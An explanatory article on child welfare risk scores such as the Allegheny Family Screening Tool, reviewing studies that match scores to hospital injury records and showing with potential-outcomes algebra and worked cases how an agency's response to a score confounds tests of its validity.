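# Child welfare risk scores and later hospital visits: why the response to a score confounds tests of its validity

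## What is a child welfare risk score, and what does an agency do with it?

A child welfare risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a child when someone reports suspected abuse or neglect. The model compares the family's records with those of families reported in earlier years and ranks the child by the chance of some later bad outcome, usually on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). Child protection agencies mostly use the score when staff have a few minutes to decide whether to send someone to see the family. At that point they have very little information beyond the caller's account, because nobody from the agency has met the family about the report. US agencies receive about four million such calls a year, concerning roughly a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment with a risk score in a Colorado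 county.

The best-known model of this kind is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, asked for proposals in 2014 and chose a team from Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, according to its report *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

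To test such a score, a researcher can check after a year or two whether the high-scoring children came to more harm than the low-scoring ones. But in the meantime the agency investigates many of the high-scoring children, gives their families services and removes some of the children from their homes, and each of those steps can change what the researcher finds.

### From the hotline call to removal

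A report to a child protection hotline is called a referral. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, three-quarters of referrals come from people legally required to report, such as teachers, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. On the next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers, with at least one supervisor, reviews most of the new referrals. One member looks up the family's history with the agency, its contact with the criminal justice system and other internal records while another takes notes. The team then either screens the referral in, which means an investigator will visit, or screens it out. It screens in about 30%.

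When an agency screens out a report, it sometimes still sends a family visitor, offers light voluntary services or passes the matter to the police. Otherwise the agency takes no action, and the family often never learns that anyone reported them.

When a family is screened in, an investigator visits the home, speaks with the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrators and the person who called, and fills in risk and safety forms within 60 days. The investigator decides whether the evidence supports the allegations and whether to recommend services, which can be voluntary or mandatory. In extreme cases, the investigator seeks to place the child in foster care.

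The agency can change the child's future at each of these steps. An investigator's visit may lead a parent to drink less or a violent partner to leave, or it may only add strain to an already strained household. Services may treat the addiction behind the neglect. Removal changes the child's surroundings entirely, for better or worse. Contact can also change the records without changing the child's safety. For example, an investigator may ask for a medical examination, which adds a hospital visit that would not otherwise have happened. *Response* means anything the agency does after a referral that could change the child's outcome. Most of the response comes after the screening decision, which is when the agency uses the score.

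Pennsylvania law sorts referrals into two tracks, as Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) explain in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. Reports of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, go to the "child protective service" track, where the county must investigate every case, whatever a model predicts. Reports of neglect, truancy, parental drug use and similar risks go to the "general protective service" track, where screeners have discretion. The AFST is used only on this second track, which made up about 82% of the county's referrals during the evaluation period. The tool therefore has no part in screening the reports that allege physical abuse most directly, which matters when researchers judge it by children's injuries.

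### How records become a score

When a neglect-type call comes in, an Allegheny screener checks the details with the caller and against official data, adds any other people in the household, and matches the names to the county's data warehouse, which holds linked public-service records. The screener then runs the AFST.

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built the tool's second version, which replaced the first in late 2018. They started with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each pairing one child with one referral, and kept the 45,801 in which the agency had screened the child in. They attached 451 variables to each record from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, along with the allegation itself. They then fitted a LASSO regression, which gives each variable a weight and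 sets that weight to zero if the variable adds too little. This left 126 variables. For each new referral, the model combines the weighted values into a predicted probability that the child will enter court-ordered care outside the home within two years.

That target does not include injury. The first version also had a second target, a repeat referral within two years of a screen-out, and screeners saw the higher of the two scores. The developers dropped the second target because repeat calls often come from custody disputes, and because Black children are most over-represented at the referral stage.

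The developers then rank the predicted probabilities and divide them into twenty bands, each holding 5% of the child records, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5%. A score of 20 means that removal is more likely for that child than for nearly all the others, though it may still be unlikely. It does not mean that the child is at twice the risk of a child who scores 10.

The screener sees one score per referral, which is the highest score of any child on it. If a baby scores 6 and an older half-brother on the same referral scores 19, the screener sees 19. This is probably one reason why 24% of referrals fall into the county's high-risk category, which covers the top three score bands, even though those bands hold only 15% of child records by construction.

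### The rules that tie action to the score

Version 2 introduced that category. If the highest score on a referral was above 17 and any child on it was aged 16 or under, the software displayed a "high-risk protocol" message instead of the number and made investigation the default. If the highest score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, it displayed a "low-risk protocol" message and recommended a screen-out. Only 4% of referrals met the low-risk criteria. For the remaining 72%, the screener saw the number on a green-to-red bar, with no recommendation. Supervisors could override either protocol, but they had to give written reasons for not investigating a high-risk referral.

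Allegheny County has since loosened the low-risk rule, which its April 2024 research summary gives as a score of 1 to 12 with all children aged 7 or older. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince date the change to 26 October 2019. The high-risk rule still starts at a score of 18, but the documents differ slightly on age. The county's summary has at least one child "younger than 16", the evaluators have "age 16 or under", and the developers' 2019 report contains both wordings. The county's web page about the tool gives no newer thresholds and lists no version after the second. But the county re-estimated the model's weights in July 2019, and its 2024 summary labels scores from that month onwards as version 3. "The AFST" therefore refers to a series of models, and a test of one does not automatically apply to the next.

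The table below indicates how much the rules matter in practice. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared neglect-type referrals from January 2015 to July 2016, before any tool existed, with referrals from late October 2019 onwards. They calculated scores for the earlier referrals afterwards, so no screener had seen them. The first pair of columns gives the investigation rates. The second pair gives those rates multiplied by the share of investigated children whom the agency accepted for services.

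| Risk group | Investigated, before the tool | Investigated, with the tool | Investigated and accepted for services, before | Investigated and accepted for services, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31% | 19% | 7% | 3% |
| Low | 36% | 27% | 10% | 5% |
| Medium | 47% | 40% | 15% | 9% |
| High | 52% | 53% | 20% | 20% |
| High-risk protocol | 51% | 82% | 24% | 42% |

Before the tool, a child in the top group was between three and four times as likely to end up with services as a child in the bottom group. With the tool, the ratio was about thirteen. The tool does not account for all of this increase. These are raw rates, the two periods are three years apart, the county changed several other policies in between, and the pandemic began in the middle of the second period. Adjusting for the mix of cases reduces the rise in investigations for the top group from 31 percentage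 points to 21. The evaluators say that they cannot cleanly separate the tool's effect from the changes around it. For testing the score, though, the cause of the increase matters less than the fact that children with high scores get much more of a response than children with low ones, a gap that existed before screeners saw the scores.

The table also shows how often staff departed from the defaults. They screened out about 18% of high-risk-protocol referrals and investigated about 19% of low-risk ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the county's guidelines as strongly encouraging staff to investigate the referrals with the highest scores, which seems about right.

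Other places attach no rule to the score. In the Colorado county, teams could choose whether to look at it and kept full discretion over the decision. Staff may not care much about most scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to very high and very low ones. Even then, they seldom changed a decision to match the score, and they explained the mismatch by saying that the model relied on old history and did not account for context.

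Allegheny County's 2024 summary says that once a screener has decided to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker ever sees the score, so that it cannot influence their findings or a decision to remove the child. If so, the score affects the child only through the screening decision, which makes its influence easier to trace. Two details in the evaluators' appendix make this slightly less certain. In 2018 the county gave the score to its field screeners, who visit some families, chiefly those with very young children. And when the tool was introduced, the county's offices adopted a "one caseworker" model in which, as the evaluators describe it, the worker who screened in a referral also investigated it. If that description is right, some investigators may have known the score.

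### Accurate about what?

The predictive validity of a score is how well it ranks or estimates the later outcome it is meant to indicate. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen child who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. Suppose that a court later removes two of five children from their homes. Those two had scores of 18 and 9, and the other three had 12, 6 and 3. There are six ways to pair a removed child with one who stayed at home. The removed child has the higher score in every pair except 9 and 12, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 83%. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

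For version 2 of the AFST, Vaithianathan and colleagues report an AUC of 76%, with 74% for Black children and 77% for other children. They had published slightly higher figures for version 1, but later acknowledged that those were overstated because one sibling could be in the data used to build the model and another in the data used to test it.

An AUC of 76% is a respectable result for predicting removal, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model predicts danger to children, because removal is something the agency does. A judge has to order it, but only after a screener has passed the case to an investigator and the investigator has brought it to the judge. Suppose the children in two families are equally unsafe, but one family has a long file with the county and the other has none. If caseworkers are quicker to remove children from families with long files, a model built on past removals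 will give the first family the higher score, and later removals will seem to confirm it. The developers concede that models of this type "may be predicting the risk of institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying risk of harm.

Removal is still a reasonable outcome to predict. Grimon and Mills, whose Colorado tool also predicts it, call removal one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files, which seems fair compared with repeat calls and caseworkers' opinions. But severe concern covers many things besides injury. Neglect allegations lead to more than 75% of US removals into foster care, according to a United Nations report summarised in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, and many of these allegations stem from problems of poverty, such as unstable housing or a lack of food. A model that predicts removal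 therefore mostly predicts how agencies respond to neglect.

Among high-risk-protocol children referred in Allegheny County while the tool was in use, 9.3% of those the county investigated were removed from home within 180 days, compared with 2.8% of those it screened out. The gap almost certainly arises both because investigations lead to removals and because screeners picked out the children in the most danger, but these percentages can't show how much each contributes.

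This is confounding, which occurs when two things go together in the data and a third is tied to both, so that anyone who takes the link at face value gets a wrong answer. In the example, the danger at home is tied to both investigation and removal. In a test of a risk score, the agency's response is tied to both the score and the child's later harm. High-scoring children get more of that response, and it changes what happens to them or what people record about them. A screener would most like to know the risk without a response, meaning the chance that the child would come to harm if the agency did nothing. Nobody observes that for a child whom the agency has investigated.

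To avoid the circularity, the developers looked for an outcome that the agency doesn't record. They linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use, and found that children with higher scores had more hospital and emergency visits for injuries. Using hospital records was sensible, because doctors rather than caseworkers decide what goes into them. But the agency is still involved in the child's life between the referral and the hospital visit.

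### Who uses these tools

Many more states have considered predictive analytics in child welfare than use it. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered it. In December 2025, 21 state and local agencies attended a meeting on the subject at the federal government's invitation. By StateScoop's count, only four of the states represented had counties with such a model: California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania. Oregon's inclusion is doubtful, because Grimon and Mills cite a June 2022 news report that the state had dropped its tool.

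According to Safe and Stable Futures, a group that campaigns for these models, agencies use them in Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania; Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado; Los Angeles County; and all of Idaho. StateScoop also lists New York City. Not all of them use the score for the same purpose. Los Angeles County, for instance, gives it to supervisors of investigations already under way, so it can influence the response at a later stage than in Allegheny.

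The federal government now wants many more agencies to use predictive risk models. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, an issue brief published on 5 March 2026 by the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency responsible for child welfare, presents these models as an important advance on the checklists that most agencies fill in by hand. ACF describes the checklists as slow, error-prone and barely predictive, and says the models are more accurate and consistent and need far less staff time. It recommends the models for hotline screening and several other tasks, including recruiting foster carers, and cites trials and quasi-experiments as evidence that they have the potential to improve child safety. ACF has since awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions for pilots.

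The claim that a model is more accurate needs different evidence from the claim that it improves child safety. As evidence of accuracy, Allegheny County's 2024 summary cites a California comparison between a predictive model and the state's existing checklist. Among the 7% of children whom each method ranked as most at risk, 74.9% of the model's group later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of the checklist's group. The model's group also had more repeat referrals and more substantiated allegations. But the agency decides on both foster care and substantiation, and a repeat referral is a call to its own hotline, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at finding the children who would get hurt.

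## What did the studies that matched scores to hospital records find?

Among children reported to Allegheny County, those with the highest risk scores were about three times as likely as low-scoring children to visit the local children's hospital with an injury, and about ten times as likely to visit with an injury from abuse (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020). These figures look like strong evidence that a model trained on removals also identifies children who get hurt.

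The study covered 47,305 children reported for alleged abuse or neglect between April 2010 and May 2016. The county had not yet introduced its tool, so the researchers calculated the scores afterwards. They then matched the children probabilistically to emergency and inpatient records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, counting two records as the same child when enough identifying details agreed. The main comparison is between the top 5% of scores and the bottom 50%, which leaves out the 45% in between.

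| Reason for hospital visit | Top 5% of scores, per 100 children (95% interval) | Bottom 50% of scores, per 100 children (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 (13.1 to 15.9) | 4.9 (4.7 to 5.2) |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.6) | 0.2 (0.2 to 0.3) |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.4) | 0.1 (0.1 to 0.1) |

One copy of the study's abstract gives these rates per 1,000 children, and another gives them per 100. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* (2020), a trade report from the week of publication, also gives them per 1,000. The margins of error show that per 100 is right. An interval from 13.1 to 15.9 around a rate of 14.5 per 100 implies a group of about 2,400 children, and 5% of the study's 47,305 children is 2,365. If the rate were per 1,000, the same interval would imply about 28,000 children,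 more than half of those in the study. So roughly one in seven of the highest-scoring children had an injury visit, compared with one in twenty of the low-scoring children.

The tenfold ratio for abuse injuries is less useful to a screener than it sounds. Two per cent of the top group, or about 47 children, had an abuse injury. The bottom half had a tenth of that rate but ten times as many children, so it also had about 47 with an abuse injury. An agency that investigated only the top 5% would therefore miss more than half of the children who had an abuse injury, because some were in the middle group too.

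It is also unclear how many of these injuries came after the referral. The hospital records run from 2002 to 2015, so they start eight years before the first referral and stop a few months before the last. A child whose only referral came in 2016 had no follow-up. The abstract places the injuries in a "follow-up period", which should mean after the referral, but the researchers do not explain there how they handled hospital visits before a referral or referrals made after the records stop.

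### Injuries before and after the score

The order of the injury and the score matters because an injury can raise a later score. Suppose a three-year-old girl arrives at hospital with a burn, and a nurse reports the family. Two years later a teacher reports the family again, and the model, which counts earlier referrals, gives the girl a score of 18. If a researcher matches that score to the burn, the score will seem to have predicted the burn, even though the burn came first and helped raise the score.

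The developers' first hospital check, which Allegheny County published in its original 2017 report on the tool, had this weakness. It compared the highest score each child had ever received with hospital visits from the whole period from 2002 to 2015. Of the children whose highest score was 20, 3.14% had a visit for physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those whose highest score was 1. The figures were 0.65% and 0.03% for self-inflicted injuries, and 5.25% and 3.79% for accidental falls, a much smaller relative difference. If high-scoring families just went to hospital more often, visits for falls and assaults should have risen by similar proportions. The steeper rise in assaults doesn't necessarily mean that parents were responsible, though, because the category covers assaults by anyone, including other teenagers, and the model takes account of a child's own juvenile justice record.

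The same report contains a comparison in the correct order, with scores that came before the hospital visits. The developers started from the visits and looked up the scores the children had received in the previous two years. Children who came in after an assault had averaged 15.0, compared with 12.0 for those who came in after a fall. The developers then looked at scores from the two years after a visit, leaving out referrals in the first 30 days because the visit itself might have prompted them. For self-harm, the average was 14.5 before the visit and 17.0 after it. The two averages come from different sets of children, but one would expect such a rise if the injury, or whatever caused it, was added to the county's records.

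For version 2 of the tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues paired scores with injuries in four ways. They used either the child's highest score or the score from a randomly chosen referral, and for each they counted either all injuries or only those that came after the score. Choosing a referral at random and counting only later injuries is the cleanest method, because every injury counted follows the score and children with many referrals get no extra chances of a high score. The developers report that injuries, abusive injuries and suicide attempts all rose with the score.

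They also used odds ratios to compare referrals in the county's high-risk category with all the others. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups. For rare outcomes, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' rates.

| Hospital visit after the referral | All children (95% interval) | Black children (95% interval) | Non-Black children (95% interval) |
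|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 (1.67 to 1.80) | 1.41 (1.35 to 1.48) | 1.89 (1.79 to 2.00) |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 (1.34 to 1.59) | 1.23 (1.10 to 1.37) | 1.60 (1.41 to 1.83) |
| Suicide | 1.71 (1.48 to 1.97) | 1.30 (1.05 to 1.60) | 2.23 (1.83 to 2.72) |
| Cancer | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.61) | 0.90 (0.61 to 1.32) | 1.68 (1.16 to 2.43) |

These associations are far weaker than those in the 2020 study. In that study, the relative gap was much wider for abuse injuries than for injuries in general. Here it is narrower for abuse injuries, which is odd if the score mainly detects maltreatment. The associations are weaker partly because the 2019 analysis compares about a quarter of referrals with all the rest, instead of comparing the two extremes, and counts every child on a referral as high-risk if one of them scores 18 or more.

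That doesn't explain why the pattern reversed. The two analyses probably define abusive injury differently. The 2019 interval for abusive injury is so narrow that it must rest on at least about 2,000 records, whereas the 2020 rates imply a few hundred children. Repeat referrals account for some of the difference. The 82,211 records in the 2019 analysis belong to 46,507 children, so one injured child with four referrals can count four times. The developers mention no adjustment for this repetition, and without one, all the intervals in the table are too narrow.

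Deaths are a stricter test than hospital visits and depend less on how families use hospitals. Vaithianathan and colleagues looked at deaths and near-deaths that met the state's criteria for a maltreatment review and happened more than 50 days after a referral. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 0.074 more such events per 1,000 children (interval 0.040 to 0.108), or about 1.4 more per 1,000 over the whole scale. The estimate is based on few cases. The 2017 report counted only 21 children who met the 50-day condition over almost five years, and the county had screened out ten of them.

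### Cancer as a placebo outcome

The developers included cancer as a placebo outcome, one that maltreatment should not affect. If high-scoring children had more recorded injuries only because their families used the hospital more, or because the children were easier to match to hospital records, they should also have more recorded cancer visits. If injuries rise with the score but cancer visits don't, those explanations become less likely.

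In 2020, Vaithianathan and colleagues found no association between scores and cancer. In their 2019 report, they had seen no "strong correlation" and took this to suggest that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". Their figures don't support that conclusion. The odds ratio for cancer among all children has an interval from 0.95 to 1.61, which includes both 1, meaning no association, and 1.46, the odds ratio for abusive injury. Childhood cancer is so rare that the test can't distinguish between no association and one as strong as the association with abusive injury.

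Among non-Black children, high scores were associated with cancer. The odds ratio was 1.68, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injury in the same children, and the confidence interval excludes 1. This may be due to chance, especially as the intervals are probably too narrow, or to the way children were matched to hospital records. A family that has dealt with the county many times probably has more complete names, birth dates and social security numbers on file, which would make its children easier to find in the hospital's records. In that case, the injury figures for non-Black children are also too high.

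Even a clear finding that scores are unrelated to cancer visits would rule out only explanations that affect injuries and cancer alike. It would not rule out home hazards such as a dangerous staircase, which cause injuries but not cancer, or caseworkers asking doctors to look at bruises, which adds injury visits but not cancer visits. Cancer is also a poor check on whether families use different hospitals, because a child with cancer will probably go to the specialist children's hospital wherever the family lives, while a child with a broken wrist may go to the nearest emergency department.

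### Scores calculated from birth records

Calculating a risk score at birth keeps a child's earlier injuries out of it. Rhema Vaithianathan and her co-authors tried this in New Zealand in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* (2018). They built a model on children born in 2010 to predict which of them would have a substantiated finding of maltreatment, and used it to score children born in 2011. Those in the top 10% were 4.8 times as likely as the rest to die between the ages of about one month and one year, and twice as likely to go into hospital. For the top 20%, the ratios were 4.2 and 1.8. New Zealand never put the model into use.

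A newborn has no history of injuries, so the score came before the outcomes. But the comparison group is all other children born that year, most of whom had never been reported to an agency. The two groups therefore probably differ more in income, housing and health than two groups of reported children would. Many deaths in the first year also result from illness, so death is a less precise measure of maltreatment than an abuse injury.

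*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) tested the model behind Hello Baby, Allegheny County's voluntary support programme for new parents. The county runs the model six weeks after a birth, unless the family has opted out, to predict whether the child will be removed from home by the age of three. The researchers applied it to 52,520 children born between 2012 and 2015. Children with the top 5% of scores were 5.5 times as likely as the others (interval 3.4 to 9.0) to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. That works out at 8 per 1,000 children in the top group, or roughly 21 of the 93 or so who died or nearly died from these causes.

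### What else could link a high score to an injury?

*Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), Auckland University of Technology's announcement of the Pittsburgh results, quotes Vaithianathan's view that the results were "settling a longstanding debate" over whether removal can stand in for harm. She is partly right, because the scores also rise with injuries in a hospital's records and with deaths, so it is now hard to argue that these models predict only caseworkers' habits. She also suggests that more intervention for children at high risk of removal may help reduce harm. That depends on whether the intervention works, which injury rates can't show.

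Her reading of the racial difference is more doubtful. Because the score tracks injuries more closely among white children, she concludes that agencies may be under-protecting them. The same pattern could mean that Black children get high scores for reasons less related to injury, and the problem would then be unnecessary investigations of Black families. The data may also contain a labelling error. The 2020 abstract describes 59.6% of the children as Black, but Black children make up only 44% of the 2019 records from the same county.

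Poverty is the most obvious alternative explanation. Poor children get hurt more often for reasons unrelated to how their parents treat them, such as busy roads and bad housing. Poverty also enters the score almost directly, because version 2 of the Allegheny tool uses the local poverty rate, the mother's education, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the birth.

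The Hello Baby study gives some idea of how much poverty can explain. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the model with two simple rules for choosing about 5% of families. One picked Medicaid families at random, and the other picked mothers aged 19 or under. Children chosen by these rules were 2.8 to 3.3 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die, compared with 5.5 times for children chosen by the model. The researchers conclude that the model is far better than the rules at finding children in danger.

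This comparison understates the role of poverty. The Medicaid rule covered only 2,719 of the 14,562 Medicaid families and left the rest in the comparison group, which narrowed the gap. Grouping all the Medicaid families together suggests that their children were at least six times as likely as other children to die or nearly die in these ways. Medicaid families also made up 88% of the model's top group, compared with 28% of all births. Among Medicaid families alone, high-scoring children had roughly double the risk of other children, down from 5.5 times in the full comparison. This is rough arithmetic on a few dozen cases, but it suggests that the model predicts risk better than poverty alone, and that the headline figure greatly exaggerates how much better.

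The model seems to pick out families in severe trouble of many kinds, some of which endanger a child without any abuse or neglect, so the information it adds may not be specific to maltreatment. Mothers in the top group were about 15 times as likely as other mothers to become homeless and 30 times as likely to spend a night in the county jail. These ratios are much higher than the one for serious harm to the child.

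A study from New York suggests that even a model that predicts maltreatment poorly can pass the injury test. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (Pac, Glied and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims to predict which children would receive a diagnosis code for suspected or confirmed maltreatment. The model had an AUC of 62%, and it flagged about nine in ten of the children who never received such a code. Among those same children, the quarter with the highest predicted risk were still 1.84 times as likely as the lowest quarter to have an injury-related emergency visit in the following year. Some of those injuries may have been abuse that doctors missed. But the model's strongest predictors included earlier emergency visits and the number of claims, and children who have often needed emergency care tend to need it again. All the children were born into Medicaid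 coverage, so this pattern can appear even without a wide gap in income.

Hospital referrals can also create a link between scores and injuries, because doctors must report suspected maltreatment. If a doctor treats a broken leg and then calls the hotline, any return visits for the same leg come after the referral and can look like new injuries. The Allegheny developers do not mention requiring a gap between referral and injury for the 2019 odds ratios, although they used one for deaths. Return visits would inflate the association only if hospital referrals tend to get higher scores than other referrals, which is possible because the first version of the tool considered who had made the report. The effect is probably modest, because Allegheny County included only neglect-type referrals when it first linked its records to the hospital's, which leaves out most reports of physical abuse.

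Earlier injuries can also influence a score calculated before the injury being studied. Version 2 counts a child's referrals over the previous 90, 365 and 548 days, along with past allegations such as physical altercations and medical neglect. A boy whose injuries have led to several reports will therefore tend to score high. He will probably also get hurt again, whether because his father hits him or because he often climbs on things. The cause may not matter to a screener who only wants a forecast. But to test whether the model finds danger that nobody had noticed, researchers need to compare children who have the same history of injuries but different scores.

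The hospital records are incomplete too. Only about a quarter of the 64,371 children in the county's first linkage appeared in the hospital's records in nearly 14 years, even though the developers say most of the county's children use that hospital. The rest count as uninjured, but while some never needed emergency care, others went elsewhere, and the matching presumably missed some. The developers also dropped 19% of the hospital records because they lacked a diagnosis code or an admission time. If these gaps are spread evenly across the scores, they lower every rate and leave the ratios roughly unchanged. But if low-scoring families more often live in the suburbs and use a nearer hospital, the ratios are too high.

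Statewide records largely avoid that problem. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills linked one county's referrals to hospital admissions across the state, and they describe the county's score as informative about later harm to children. The association is therefore unlikely to be specific to one hospital in Pittsburgh. Poverty remains a possible explanation in Colorado too, because low-income children had higher rates of harm among the families whose scores staff could not see.

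## Why can the same hospital figures fit both a valid score and a worthless one?

The gap in injuries between high-scoring and low-scoring children depends on how much danger the children were in, what the agency did about it, and any extra hospital visits its involvement prompted. Very different combinations can produce the same figures.

### Two outcomes for every child

Statisticians deal with this by giving each child two possible outcomes, only one of which happens. Take a boy whose teacher has reported his family. Y(1) stands for whether he goes to hospital with an injury in the following year if the agency responds, and Y(0) for whether he does if the agency does nothing. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If an investigator visits the family, the hospital's records will contain Y(1), and nobody will ever find out Y(0). Medical researchers have the same difficulty with treated patients.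 *Prediction under interventions* (2023) explains that the usual check, comparing a forecast with what happened, doesn't work when the forecast is about what would have happened under a different treatment.

The average of Y(0) among children with a given score is their risk without a response. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) argue that a hotline screener needs this number. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. It compares four ways of defining a patient's risk when some patients start treatment during follow-up, and finds that only the risk patients would face without the treatment can inform the decision to start it.

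The observed injury rate is related to this risk by a short piece of algebra. Take all the children with the same score, and let p be the share of them who got a response. Their observed rate is an average over two groups:

observed rate = (1 − p) × (average Y(0) of children without a response) + p × (average Y(1) of children with a response)

Now add and subtract p × (average Y(0) of children with a response). The Y(0) terms combine into the average for everyone with that score, which leaves:

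observed rate = risk without a response + p × (average of Y(1) − Y(0) among children with a response)

In standard notation, this is E[Y | s] = E[Y(0) | s] + p(s) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1, s], where E is an average, T = 1 means a response and s is the score.

The last term covers two different things. The response effect is the change in actual harm, which one hopes is a reduction. The detection effect is a change in recorded harm that comes from extra medical visits or closer recording, while the child is exactly as safe as before. Separating them gives:

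observed rate = risk without a response + p × response effect + p × detection effect

The left-hand side comes from the hospital's records and p comes from the agency's files, which leaves one equation with three unknowns for each score. The equation also assumes that hospitals accurately record injuries to children the agency left alone. If doctors miss some of those injuries, the first term is the recorded risk, which is lower than the real risk.

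### Four cases, two results

Suppose 1,000 children score high and 1,000 score low, and the agency responds to all of the high scorers and none of the low scorers. The table shows four possible situations.

| Case | Injuries without a response (high scorers, low scorers) | What the response does for high scorers | Injury visits in the hospital's records (high scorers, low scorers) |
|---|---|---|---|
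| A | 200, 50 | Prevents 150 injuries | 50, 50 |
| B | 50, 50 | Nothing | 50, 50 |
| C | 50, 50 | Adds 100 recorded visits but no injuries | 150, 50 |
| D | 150, 50 | Nothing | 150, 50 |

In case A, the score is very good: it picks out children at four times the usual risk, and the agency protects them so well that they end up no worse off than anyone else. In case B, the score is worthless. In either case, a researcher with the hospital's records finds a rate of 5% in both groups and will probably conclude that the score has failed. That conclusion is correct in case B, but in case A, an agency that stopped responding to high scorers because of this finding would have 150 more injured children.

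Cases C and D both give hospital figures of 15% for high scorers and 5% for low scorers, so in both cases the researcher reports that high-scoring children are three times as likely to get hurt. This is true in case D, but in case C the high scorers are in no more danger than the low scorers, and their figure is higher because caseworkers keep sending them to doctors.

The AUC, with ties counted as half, has the same problem. Measured against the hospital's records, it is 50% in cases A and B and 64% in cases C and D. Measured against what would have happened without a response, it is 67% in A, 50% in B and C, and 64% in D. A larger study wouldn't help. With a million children, the researcher would know the 15% rate more precisely, but cases C and D would still fit equally well.

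Something like case A has happened in medicine. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia, built to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma low risks because hospitals had treated them intensively and most had survived. Sending them home would have taken away the care that made them look safe. Such a model estimates what van Geloven and colleagues call the risk "under current care". This estimate is a good forecast as long as care stays the same, but a poor guide to whether a patient needs that care.

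A test against recorded outcomes can even favour the worse of two models. Coston and colleagues demonstrated this with 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the outcomes with and without treatment. Treatment cut each case's risk by 90%, and 55% of cases received it, so 17% had the bad outcome instead of the 40% that would have had it without treatment. The researchers built one model to predict the recorded outcome and another to predict the outcome without treatment. The first looked better when they checked both models against the recorded outcomes, even though the second was better at predicting the true untreated outcomes.

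### Risk, response and display

A score can predict risk correctly without being much use. In case D, it ranks the children correctly, but acting on it achieves nothing because the response doesn't work. An agency may want to reach the children in most danger or those it can help most, and these aren't necessarily the same children. The county's model in Colorado predicts a child's risk, but Grimon and Mills think the teams there also considered how much good another investigation would do.

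The effect of showing the score to staff is separate, and depends on whether it changes what they do. Suppose staff would investigate 500 of 1,000 high-scoring children without seeing the score, and the same 500 plus another 300 if they saw it. If an investigation lowers the chance of injury by an average of five percentage points for those 300 children, showing the score prevents 15 injuries. If investigations have no effect on injuries, showing the score prevents none, however accurate it is. A worthless score could also prevent 15 injuries if it led staff to investigate 300 extra children who benefited just as much.

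The effect of displaying a score therefore doesn't measure its accuracy. Even an accurate score may change nothing if staff ignore it or have already worked out the same thing from the file. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see the score, the agency placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, and fewer reports followed. The fall in reports depended on the score, how supervisors reacted to it, and how the placements and services affected the children, so it is good evidence of their combined effect but doesn't show how accurate the score was.

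### When only some children get a response

Real agencies investigate some high scorers and some low scorers. This helps a little, because we observe Y(0) for the children they don't investigate. Suppose an agency investigates 70% of high scorers, and 6% of the remaining 30% later go to hospital with an injury. Those uninvestigated children contribute 0.30 × 6%, or 1.8 percentage points, to the group's risk without a response. The other 70% could add anywhere from 0 to 70 points, depending on how many of them would have been injured without an investigation, so the risk for the whole group could be anywhere from 1.8% to 71.8%.

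Suppose the agency investigates 30% of low scorers, and 4% of the rest have an injury visit. The uninvestigated children contribute 0.70 × 4%, or 2.8 points, so the risk without a response is between 2.8% and 32.8%. This range overlaps the one for high scorers, so the figures don't establish which group is at more risk. High scorers' risk could be as much as 69 points higher than low scorers' or as much as 31 points lower.

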